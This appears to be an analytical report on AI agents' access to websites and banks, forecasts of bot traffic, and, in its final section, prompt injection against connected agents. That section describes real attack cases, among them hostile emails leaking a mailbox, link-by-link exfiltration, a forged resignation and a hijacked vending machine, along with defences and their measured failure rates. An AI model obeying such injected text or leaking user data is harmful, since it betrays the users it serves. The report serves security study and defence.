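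The banks also have money at stake. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move savings out of checking accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. A household with $10,000 in checking earns about $10 a year at 0.1% and $400 at 4%. Few people bother to move their money every month, but an agent would. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

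So far there is little evidence of harm. Gulf News, relaying Reuters and Axios, found no confirmed reports of customers losing money (Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*). Schwab was blocking only about 10 to 20 attempts by agents a week. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said he thought the number was low because people weren't using agents that way in their financial lives (Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps*). The banks' early action could reflect caution, a wish to protect cheap deposits, or both.

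Those motives would lead to different policies once agents have a secure way in. If banks mainly worry about passwords, they should let an agent move money when it has its own login, a spending limit and a separate record of its actions. Schwab is building controlled connections through MCP, but it plans to let agents only check balances and do research, not start transactions, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. So passwords aren't Schwab's only objection, though it could still be acting out of caution, because a mistaken transfer is much harder to undo than a mistaken balance check. JPMorgan, meanwhile, is building its own cash-sweep tool, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

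Banks may not get to decide alone who gets in. A 2024 federal rule would have required them to share a customer's data, free of charge, with third parties the customer had authorised. Bank trade groups sued, a court stopped enforcement, and the regulator is now reconsidering whether banks may charge and who counts as a customer's representative. The definition of a representative could determine whether a bank has to share data with a customer's AI agent.

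### What it costs to refuse

The main reply to the permission argument is Nadella's point that refusing an agent can mean losing the customer who uses it. There is some evidence that publishers face a similar loss. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land. The drop appeared in data on people's browsing, so it wasn't just missing bot traffic. But the publishers that blocked crawlers may have differed from the rest in other ways.

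A site that blocks OpenAI's search crawler also disappears from ChatGPT's search answers, except as a plain link. Owners seem to understand this trade-off. In SEOmator's October figures, 316 sites explicitly allowed the search crawler and 279 disallowed it, while far more sites disallowed the training crawler than allowed it.

For now, Amazon has less to lose by blocking AI agents. Few people shop through them yet, and those who use them mostly do so for research and then make the purchase themselves, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*.

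Sites can also admit agents on set terms. With Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a shop publishes a machine-readable description of the steps it supports, such as checkout. An agent then sends its order in the agreed format. The shop remains the seller and can turn an order down. The protocol gives the shop the identification and control that Amazon asked Meta for, but it doesn't replace the money the shop earns from showing ads to people.

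The Universal Commerce Protocol fits the permission argument quite well, because site owners still set the terms. It mainly weakens the prediction that they will use that power to keep agents out. A retailer that earns money only from sales has good reason to let in a paying customer's agent, but one that also sells advertising has more to lose by doing so.

### Open network, private deals or separate services

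The web is still mostly open for AI to read, largely because site owners haven't acted. Zyte found that only 1.8% of sites explicitly welcome AI, while 34.1% have a robots.txt file that takes no position on it. Site owners will therefore only partly decide who gets in, because when they don't choose, the company that sets the defaults effectively does. Cloudflare has moved new sites with advertising towards refusal, and Shopify has switched on agent tools for a great many shops whose owners may never have thought about it.

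Private deals suit large companies because each AI company has to negotiate with each publisher. A shared technical format reduces the number of connectors but not the number of contracts. Collective licensing would reduce the number of contracts, because each side could sign with one intermediary. Even a deal may not be enough to give an agent access to a site. Meta has a partnership with Walmart, but Muse has still run into problems on Walmart's site, according to Dans.

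The start-ups building search and data services for agents still depend on sites built for people, which supply most of the pages they search. If those sites block them, the start-ups will have to pay for content or do without it. PYMNTS describes the start-ups as creating "a parallel internet", but the banks' read-only connections are a better example of a separate service, because they are built for software and let it do less than the customer can.

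All three arrangements can exist at once, and each kind of access will most likely get a different one. Public pages will probably stay mostly open to models, while news archives and the largest shops make deals and banks offer narrow connections of their own. Shopping is the least settled. A new agent from a small company will still be shut out if Amazon and Meta end their dispute with private terms for Muse, but it will have a way in if Amazon publishes conditions that any identified agent can meet.

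## How forecasts of this change have fared

All three answers imply how quickly the change will happen, and several people have given dates. These forecasts are easier to check than arguments about mechanisms, as long as it is clear what to count.

Rijo's *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (2026) recounts the forecasts by Cloudflare's Matthew Prince. TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) covers a forecast by Thomas Seifert, Cloudflare's finance chief. Brookings' *Connecting the dots* (2024) relays the search forecast from Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm. The forecasts about purchases come from a Search Engine Journal article by BrightEdge, which sells search-marketing software.

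| Made | Forecaster | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Seth Herd | The internet will be full of language-model agents within a year | Too early |
| February 2024 | Gartner | Search will fall 25% by 2026 | Due, but no clear result |
| June 2025 | Gartner | Companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 | Open |
| August 2025 | Gartner | 40% of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% | Due now, hard to score |
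| November 2025 | Prince | Bots will pass people in the second half of 2027 | Pages: bots were already ahead. All requests: not yet |
| March 2026 | Prince | Bots will pass people in the first half of 2027 | Same as above |
| August 2026 | Seifert | Up to 1,000 times as much bot traffic as human traffic in five years, if trends continue | Due 2031 |
| September 2026 | Prince | About 1,000 times as much in roughly five years | Due 2031 |
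| By late 2026 | BrightEdge | AI agents will pass human visits by the end of 2026 | Due now |
| By late 2026 | Forrester | Agents will play a role in 75% of business purchases in 2027 | Open |
| By late 2026 | Gartner | Agents will handle 90% of business purchasing by 2028 | Open |
| By late 2026 | McKinsey | Agents could orchestrate $3 trillion to $5 trillion of commerce by 2030 | Open |

Only Herd's forecast has clearly failed. Prince's first two are the only ones anyone claims came true early, and that claim is weak.

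### Did bots pass people early?

At the Web Summit conference in November 2025, somebody asked Prince when bot traffic would pass human traffic. Cloudflare checked its data and predicted the second half of 2027. It repeated the analysis for the South by Southwest festival in March 2026 and moved the date to the first half of 2027. In May, Prince's staff told him that bots had already passed humans. On 3 June he wrote, "Welp, that happened faster than I predicted," in a post quoted in NDTV's *Bots Surpass Human Traffic Online For First Time In Internet History* (2026).

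On this account Cloudflare was too cautious twice, which makes its next forecast sound cautious too. But Prince's announcement used the count of page requests, and on that count bots were already ahead when he made his first forecast. Cloudflare (2025) had published the figures in its review of the year:

| Date | Bots' share of page requests |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 57% |
| Early June 2025 | at least 62.5% |
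| 2 December 2025 | 53% |
| 3 June 2026 (Prince's post) | 57.4% |

The figure for June 2025 is a lower bound. Bots with no AI label then had a share of requests 25 percentage points larger than people's, so people sent at most 37.5% of requests, the share they would have had if AI bots had sent nothing. The annual review and the live chart may classify visitors slightly differently, so small differences between these rows are unreliable. But bots sent more than half of requests at every date, and their share when Prince announced the crossing was about the same as 17 months earlier.

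Prince probably had a different count in mind in 2025. Two months before Web Summit, bots sent around 30% of all web traffic, according to FlowingData's *bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025). Someone starting from that figure could reasonably expect bots to overtake humans in 2027, which would make no sense starting from 53%, already a majority.

If Prince meant all requests, bots still haven't overtaken humans. TechnologyChecker's figures imply about 0.42 bot requests for each human one in September 2025 and 0.57 a year later. If that ratio keeps growing by 36% a year, it will reach 1 in the middle of 2028. One year of data is weak support for a projection, especially as Cloudflare may have changed its classification in September. But by this measure, both of Prince's dates look slightly too early rather than far too late.

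flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* accuses Prince of ignoring the all-traffic figure, still about two-thirds human, to help sell Cloudflare's system for charging crawlers. The blog is right about the two figures. It hasn't shown that Prince lied, since Cloudflare labels its chart as covering HTML pages, and he may simply have used the chart his staff gave him.

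Imperva's competing count doesn't support his forecast either. It already had bots ahead of humans in 2024, and the *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts them at just over 53% of web traffic in 2025, up two points.

### A thousand bot requests for each human one

Seifert gave the 1,000-fold forecast on an earnings call on 6 August 2026. He said that "if the current trends continue", non-human traffic would be "as much as" 1,000 times human traffic in five years. In September, Prince said on The Verge's *Decoder* podcast that Cloudflare now expects the same number, which is closer to a central estimate than Seifert's conditional upper limit. Dagens PS's *Fler bottar än människor på nätet* gives the date as 2030, which would need even faster growth.

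Both men said their earlier predictions had been wrong. Prince added "the giant caveat that I've gone wrong so far in every prediction".

Neither man's quoted words specify page requests or all requests. Page requests are the more generous starting point, because bots already lead there. In June 2026 bots sent 57.4 page requests for every 42.6 from people, a ratio of 1.35. To reach 1,000 in five years, the ratio has to grow each year by a factor of

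(1000 / 1.35)^(1/5) ≈ 3.75

That means doubling about every six months, ten times in a row. Recent growth has been much slower:

| Assumed growth | Bot requests per human request after five years |
|---|---|
| Imperva's rate, 2024 to 2025 (ratio up 8% a year) | about 2 |
| Cloudflare's page requests, December 2025 to June 2026 (ratio up 43% a year) | about 8 |
| AI bots triple every year, other bots don't grow | about 110 |
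| Ratio grows 3.75 times a year | 1,000 |

The second row favors Prince because it starts from a low point. If you start from June 2025 instead, the ratio fell over the year.

The third row extrapolates from HUMAN Security's finding that AI traffic nearly tripled in 2025. AI crawlers and assistants make up about a third of bot requests today. There is no obvious reason for requests from search indexers and uptime monitors to grow a thousandfold, so AI bots would have to supply nearly all the growth. Their requests would need to multiply by about 4.7 each year, rather than by 3.75.

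The forecast also assumes that human traffic stays roughly flat, according to Teknófilo's *Cloudflare prevé 1.000 veces más tráfico de bots que de personas*. But Cloudflare's review found that in 2025, traffic excluding bots peaked at 19% above its January level. If people's requests grew that much every year, bots' requests would have to multiply by about 4.5 each year to reach the forecast ratio.

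The best argument for the forecast is that some kinds of AI traffic are growing fast enough to make it come true. Live fetches rose more than 21-fold between January and early December 2025, according to Cloudflare's review, and agents' daily requests later grew about 18-fold in a year. If agents now send 1% of bots' page requests and that number keeps growing 18-fold a year, they would send 1,000 requests for each human one in less than four years.

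That calculation shows how easily extrapolating a new product's growth rate can produce a huge number. If 1% of people use an agent, its user base can grow 18-fold once, but a second 18-fold increase would require more users than there are people. After the first increase, growth has to come from each user delegating more or each task taking more requests.

Prince expects each task to take far more requests. In his shopping example, an agent visits 5,000 sites, which he said agents will "often" do, according to Search Engine Land. In Siteline's test, one of the few measurements, a typical run made three requests for one product. At that rate, an agent comparing 20 products would make 60 requests, about 1% of the 5,000 in Prince's example.

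Readers can check the forecast before 2031. If the ratio grows 3.75 times a year from June 2026, bots should send about 63% of page requests by August 2026, 83% by June 2027 and 95% by June 2028. The actual figure for August 2026 was nearly 58%. Two months of data are weak evidence, particularly in summer, but growth so far has been slower than forecast.

The forecast could come true even if language models contribute little, because the count includes every bot. On the site described in Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare*, what appeared to be the largest AI crawler was a program searching for login details under a nonprofit's name.

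### What could slow the growth

If human traffic stayed flat, a ratio of 1,000 would mean more than 400 times as many page requests as today, and someone would have to pay for sending and answering each one.

A person who opens 100 pages a day opens about 3,000 a month. At a ratio of 1,000 bot fetches to each page a person opens, bots would fetch 3 million pages a month for that person. If a language model read all of them at 2,000 tokens a page, it would process 6 billion tokens. At $0.07 per million tokens, the 2024 price quoted earlier for a model like the first ChatGPT's, that would cost $420 a month, which few people would pay for an assistant.

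The price had fallen nearly 300-fold in the two years before that, so another 20-fold drop, to about $21 a month, is quite possible. A bot can also download a page without a model reading all of it. I think token prices are more likely to delay the growth than to prevent it.

Site owners' costs depend on how many requests they receive, whether or not a model reads the page. Seifert told investors that if traffic grows as he expects, "we've got to get a lot more efficient." TechSpot notes that this is also a reason to buy Cloudflare's services.

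Caching, or keeping a copy of a page for reuse, could greatly reduce the number of requests. If 10,000 people ask their assistants about the same camera in an hour, an AI company can fetch each shop's page once and answer everyone from the copy. This works for public pages that change slowly, so it would help in Prince's example of comparing 5,000 sites. It works badly for mailboxes and for prices and stock levels, which an agent has to check just before buying.

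Blocking affects the count less than you might expect. HotHardware's *Cloudflare CEO Slams Google After Thwarting 416 Billion AI Bots* reports that Cloudflare blocked 416 billion AI bot requests in five months of 2025. Cloudflare handled an average of 81 million requests a second that year, or roughly a quadrillion in five months, so the blocked requests were about one in 2,500. Sites refuse far more crawlers now, but refused requests still count, so blocking slows the growth only when the bot's operator gives up.

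Charges could do more, depending on the price. Prince wants sites to answer bots with HTTP 402, a long-reserved code meaning "payment required", and Cloudflare is working with the payment companies Coinbase and Stripe on a way to handle the payments. He has suggested prices as low as a thousandth of a penny per page. At that price, an agent could open 5,000 pages for 5 cents, too little to deter someone buying a camera, and the 3 million pages a month would cost $30. At a cent a page, the camera search would cost $50, and developers would quickly make agents open fewer pages.

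Cloudflare sells tools that let sites charge bots for crawling, and its CEO, Matthew Prince, has said the web's future is clearly pay to crawl, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"*. But if sites charged enough to replace their advertising income, bots would probably send far fewer requests than he predicts.

### Why Herd's agents came late

Agents were still a tiny share of bot traffic in early 2026, so Herd was at least two years too early.

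In a later review, he gave several reasons for the delay. Models didn't reason step by step as well as he had hoped until companies trained them to do it, starting with OpenAI's o1. Agents also struggled to read web pages from the pages' code, which was messier than he had assumed, so they needed to work from screenshots instead. And developers were more enthusiastic about improving models than about improving agents.

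These reasons are mostly technical, unlike the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. Herd doesn't mention banks, contracts or site owners who refuse agents in his review. By late 2026 developers had largely dealt with the first two problems, and agent traffic was growing fast, as he would have predicted. If agents now spread more slowly than their abilities allow, his explanation won't fully account for the delay.

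Agents were as easy to build as he thought, but one that could finish ordinary tasks on real websites took much longer. A commercial motive can't explain his mistake.

### Gartner on search and business software

Brookings described Gartner's forecast as a 25% fall in traffic from search engines to the web by 2026, but Gartner's February 2024 announcement was about the volume of searches. Searches can rise while traffic falls, because people can search more often but click less when the answer appears on the results page.

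Pew's click rates were 8% with an AI summary and 15% without one. As a rough estimate, if the summaries caused the whole gap and the number of searches stayed the same, clicks would fall by 25% once just over half of searches showed a summary. Cloudflare reported steep losses in some heavily crawled categories, which suggests that parts of the web have already lost more than 25% of their clicks. These losses don't show that the whole web has, and they don't measure the number of searches, so Gartner's original forecast remains unproven.

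Gartner's 40% forecast for business software counts an application once its maker adds a task-specific agent, even if no customer switches it on. Software makers have strong reasons to add an agent to everything they sell, so the forecast could easily be right without businesses depending much on the agents. McKinsey also reports a figure of 40%, but it is the share of large firms that are scaling agents, not a share of applications.

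Gartner forecast that companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls. This forecast will also be hard to score, since companies rarely announce that they have dropped an internal project. Both it and the earlier forecast can come true if companies try agents widely and abandon many of them. Gartner gains whether companies adopt agents or drop them, because it advises them on both decisions.

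### Visits, influence and completed purchases

BrightEdge forecasts that AI agents will pass "human visits" at the end of 2026. This depends heavily on the definition of "agent", which for BrightEdge includes crawlers that collect training data. Even if the forecast comes true this month, it will be weak evidence of how many tasks people have handed over. On the sites BrightEdge tracks, agent activity equaled about a third of human visits from unpaid search results in August 2025 and 88% in April 2026. At that pace it would have matched them by June, so either growth slowed or the forecast refers to all human visits, not just those from search.

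The purchasing forecasts also use vague verbs. Forrester expects agents to "play a role" in business purchases, which could mean anything from summarising one brochure to placing the order. Salesforce, which sells business software, found that AI and agents "influenced" about 20% of online holiday sales worldwide in 2025, or roughly $262 billion. That figure could include a sale to a shopper who asked a chatbot about headphones and then bought them in the usual way.

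Completed purchases are much rarer. BrightEdge says only about 3% of the online retailers it works with let agents complete purchases. Purchases by agents roughly quadrupled between April and September 2026, but from a small base, and most were for small amounts. In March OpenAI refocused its shopping protocol on helping people find products. The agents it launched for businesses in November can answer shoppers' questions but can't yet complete a sale.

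These figures make Gartner's 90% by 2028 look very ambitious, though they cover consumer shops and Gartner was forecasting purchases between businesses. Letting an agent do the buying may be easier for a factory that reorders the same bolts every month than for a family choosing a sofa. McKinsey's range is for 2030, which leaves more time, but "could orchestrate" is also loosely worded. Gartner, Forrester and McKinsey sell advice to companies that worry about falling behind, and BrightEdge sells them help with being visible to AI.

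Forecasters with no product to sell would be a useful check on the predictions of companies that sell AI. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled amateurs, are best known in this field for estimating when AI will match human abilities. Those estimates don't predict adoption, because a capable agent can still lack permission to log in to a bank. A better question would be how many people, by the end of 2028, will have let an agent spend money without approving each payment. The companies that run the agents would have to publish that number to settle the question.

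### Too few results for a pattern

The table doesn't establish that forecasters tend to underestimate how much traffic bots will send, or that they overestimate how much people will let agents do. The only apparent underestimate of traffic is Prince's, and it disappears when the forecast and the result use the same count. Herd overestimated how quickly agents would spread, but he is one forecaster, and the predictions about completed purchases are for 2027 or later.

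Some of these forecasts are easier to check than others. Cloudflare publishes daily figures on bots' share of page requests, so a wrong forecast about traffic should become obvious within a year or two. There is no comparable public count of purchases that agents complete, and in 2030 a firm that predicted trillions of dollars of agent commerce will be able to choose among several definitions of the term.

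## Whether hostile text can be kept from steering connected models

How many people let agents spend money without approval will depend partly on whether strangers can take over those agents. A stranger can try without the user's password, by putting text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a product review or a shared document. OpenAI warned about this attack, called prompt injection, on its help page.

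Almost nobody in the field claims to be able to completely prevent hostile text from steering connected models. Experts disagree about whether developers can make the remaining risk small enough to tolerate, as banks and shops tolerate card fraud, or whether people should avoid connecting models to anything valuable.

### One channel for data and commands

In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, because the network sent its control signals down the same line as callers' voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but that would stop only particular tricks. In the 1980s, Signaling System 7 moved the control signals to a separate channel, so callers could no longer control the network by playing tones into the phone.

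In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), security expert Bruce Schneier argues that language models have the same flaw as the old phone network, which carried commands and calls on one channel. As the dental appointment showed, the company's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page all reach the model in one stream. Schneier doesn't think developers can simply add a second channel, because a model is useful precisely when what it reads changes what it does. An agent asked to follow the directions in a dentist's email, for example, has to take commands from data. He does expect that a researcher will someday find a way to separate commands from data.

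In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a similar argument, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack completely by marking which part of a query is the command, so that the database never runs the rest. A language model has no equivalent setting, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

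Developers label each part of the text with its source, but an experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell suggests that these labels are unreliable (described in Willison 2026). The researchers found that models judge where a passage came from largely by its style, even when the labels indicate another source. When they reworded hostile passages to no longer sound like a model's own reasoning, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although a person would have read both versions the same way.

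The programmer Simon Willison helped coin the term "prompt injection" in 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) applied the idea to real applications that fetch outside material. In this indirect form, the attacker puts instructions in that material and never talks to the model, and the user is the victim. This form matters most for a connected internet because any page or message an agent can read could contain an attack.

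### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Suppose a stranger emails instructions to someone whose agent summarises their inbox. The agent reads the email, follows the instructions and sends the stranger some of the user's private messages. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this theft, but the user gives something up in each case.

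| What the agent lacks | Why the theft fails | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | It has nothing worth stealing | Answer from the user's mail or files, or use accounts that need a login |
| Untrusted content | The attacker has nowhere to put the instructions | Browse the open web or read incoming mail |
| A way to send data out | It can't deliver what it collects | Send mail, fill in forms or open any link it likes |

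A single email tool can meet all three conditions, since a mailbox holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone and can send replies. The personal agents that companies launched in the autumn of 2026 are designed to combine all three. Meta offers an option to let Muse read mail without sending any, but Muse also has a browser, and an agent can use a browser to send out stolen data in a web address or a form.

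Willison thinks the ability to send data out is the easiest condition to remove without making an agent much less useful, and companies have usually fixed reported flaws by blocking the route the data took. But it is hard to find every route. In January 2026 researchers showed that one hostile email could make Superhuman's AI mail assistant leak the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial and medical messages. The app let emails load images from a Google address that also accepted Google Forms entries, so the data could be sent out as a form entry.

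Anthropic had limited Claude's web tool to three kinds of address: those the user typed, those its search tool returned, and those that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul, a researcher, exploited the third kind with a site whose links stood for letters. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links one after another. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it fetches.

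The three conditions describe theft, but hostile text can also do damage that doesn't require the attacker to receive any data. An agent with no way to send anything out can still delete files or give its user a false summary. In a demonstration by OpenAI, a user asked the Atlas browser's agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a hostile email in the inbox led it to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead.

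### Card fraud or an open door

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) predicts that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The NCSC's David C similarly thinks there is a good chance that developers will never stop it as thoroughly as they can stop attacks on databases.

They differ on how much a user can safely hand over in the meantime. OpenAI wants people to be able to trust its agent as they would a capable, security-aware colleague. Its plan relies heavily on making the model harder to fool. An automated attacker repeatedly looks for weaknesses, and OpenAI trains the model against the ones it finds. OpenAI also uses monitoring and has the agent ask for confirmation before important actions.

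David C puts more weight on limits outside the model. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to consider doing without a language model if they can't accept the result. He also recommends that a model reading someone's text have no more power than that person would, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and another developer. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what its user would let the stranger do. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude much of what Muse, Dots and Duet offer.

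OpenAI has since added a limit of the kind David C favours. In June 2026 it began offering ordinary ChatGPT users Lockdown Mode, which restricts the outgoing requests that could carry stolen data. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that hostile text can still distort an answer in this mode. Dane Stuckey, the company's head of security, said it suits people at elevated risk, not everyone. Willison likes the design but points out that its existence implies weaker protection in ChatGPT's default settings.

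The comparison with fraud works when losses are small and somebody covers them. If an agent reads ten hostile messages a year, obeys one in a thousand, and loses $500 each time, the expected loss is $5 a year, which a bank or an AI company could easily refund. If the same agent worked for a law firm and could leak every client's file, nobody could refund the loss, and a 1% chance each year of obeying a hostile message might be far too high.

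Millions of agents can run on copies of one model, so a message that fools one will probably fool many, whereas a con artist has to fool each employee separately. But a company that finds the weakness can retrain the model and protect all its users within days or weeks, which nobody can do for people who fall for phishing.

### What each defence guarantees

Most defences make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. For example, developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, with the system's and developer's rules above the user's requests, and the user's requests above anything in a web page or tool result. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains models this way. This training makes a model more likely to ignore a command in an email, but a new attack that differs enough from the training examples may still succeed.

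Filters inspect incoming text and remove anything that looks like an attack. Blocking known phrases does little, because an attacker can reword them. A filter that uses another language model handles rewording better, but an attacker can try to fool that model too. Some vendors claim to catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. At that rate, an attacker who sends 20 different messages would expect one to get through.

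Developers can also check a model's actions instead of the text it reads. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews each action before it runs. The reviewer doesn't have to recognise the hostile text if it recognises that the resulting action is dangerous or goes beyond the user's request. But the reviewer is also a model, so it can misjudge an action.

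Asking the user for approval is less safe than it sounds. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and, partway through, replaced one routine permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands, according to Willison. People tend to stop reading requests after approving dozens of harmless ones. The result may not apply fully to shopping, because people may pay more attention to a purchase price than to a line of code. But the personal agents all rely on approval to some extent, and Anthropic doubted it enough to make auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August.

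Isolation limits what an agent can reach, even if it has read hostile text. A developer can run the agent in a sealed environment with no passwords and few network connections, and a user of Atlas can have it browse while logged out. These barriers fully protect whatever they cover, since an agent can't leak a password it never had, but they fail if they have a gap. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only approved addresses, but these included Anthropic's own servers. Researchers showed that an attacker could make the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's account on those servers.

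### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, aims for a stronger guarantee by deciding what the agent will do before the agent reads any untrusted text. If a user says, "Find the dentist's latest email and send my sister the time of the appointment," CaMeL decides on those steps before the agent reads the email.

1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the user's mail. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox, extracts a time and sends it to the sister.
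2. Separate software runs the program and fetches the email, which the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the time.
4. The software records where that value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before sending the message, it checks those records against the developer's rules, which might forbid sending private data to a stranger.

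If the email contains a hostile instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the instruction has no effect because the program has no such step. The email can still cause the second model to return the wrong time, so the sister may turn up on the wrong day. If the program includes a choice, such as booking a new slot if the dentist has cancelled, the email can also influence which option it takes. CaMeL limits which actions an attacker can trigger, but it can't ensure the information is correct.

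Planning in advance also makes some work harder. If the user says "do whatever the dentist's email asks", the planning model can't write the steps without reading the email. It also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, because it can't look at them before writing the plan.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks, which a coordinating agent shared among four specialised ones. Adding CaMeL to every agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points, so better models seem to cope better with the restrictions. The researchers had not turned on any rules about who may receive which data, and adding those could block more tasks.

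The researchers also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together, because an agent that receives text from another treats it as a request from its user. In one test, they planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. Three agents that each followed CaMeL's design together emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass untrusted values through a separate channel that the next planning model can't read. This is close to what Signaling System 7 did for telephones. The fix lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models.

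On a different benchmark, the researchers ran 949 attacks against each model. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channel. The average without CaMeL conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% |
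| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% |

Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so adding CaMeL made it less useful with no measurable gain in security. CaMeL may still be useful for strong models, because Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attacks adapted to GPT-5.5 might do better. A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's lack of ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only about 28% of its ordinary tasks, so it may have resisted some attacks because it couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions.

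CaMeL is also a tool for developers. Willison points out that designs of this kind don't help users who themselves connect a mailbox, a browser and other tools to an agent.

### Attackers who adapt

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the largest public test of attacks on AI agents, a month-long competition in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Nearly 2,000 people tried to make agents running on 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, for example by leaking medical records or making forbidden purchases. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%.

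The competition's published success rates are higher because they count successes per session, and a session could include several attempts. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they talked to the agent directly and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material it read. Every model failed repeatedly, and attacks that worked on one company's model often worked on another's. More capable models were not consistently safer.

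In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Developers had often tested such defences against a fixed list of known attacks, or against automated attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 people.

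Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested more than 90% of the time. One defence marks which text to trust, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Some of the 12 defences were meant to stop users from misusing a model, which is a different problem from prompt injection. The tests also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, which many criminals don't have. The researchers defend this assumption as the normal standard in security, where a defence should withstand the strongest attacker who might plausibly try.

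In work from 2026, OpenAI tried to meet that standard by building a strong attacker and training models against it. Wallace and colleagues trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models while those models learned to resist. GPT-Red could change either one thing that its target read, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files. It found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than human testers had. It also took over a real vending machine that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

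OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a test based on an earlier public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model in under 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from that competition. It resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in harder sets that OpenAI had kept out of training. The first test left out the extra safeguards in OpenAI's products, so attacks should succeed less often against real users. But GPT-5.6 had already been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

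Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in July 2026 with 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. Anthropic says none of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

Within three weeks, Johann Rehberger, a well-known prompt injection researcher, reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Claude Code unpacked a downloaded archive and ran some code, without noticing that this would also run a hostile file from the archive. A reader pointed out to Willison that this wasn't strictly prompt injection, because Claude never obeyed an instruction from the attacker. The distinction matters for judging Anthropic's claim, but the hostile code runs on the owner's computer either way. In a few runs, Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude from doing so.

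A less formal test supports the view that newer models are much harder to fool. The developer Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to trick it into revealing a secret. None of the roughly 6,000 attempts succeeded. Willison was surprised and credits the companies' training, but he still advises against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage.

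### When 1% is too much

An attacker can usually try again, so even an attack with a 1% success rate can be likely to work eventually. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

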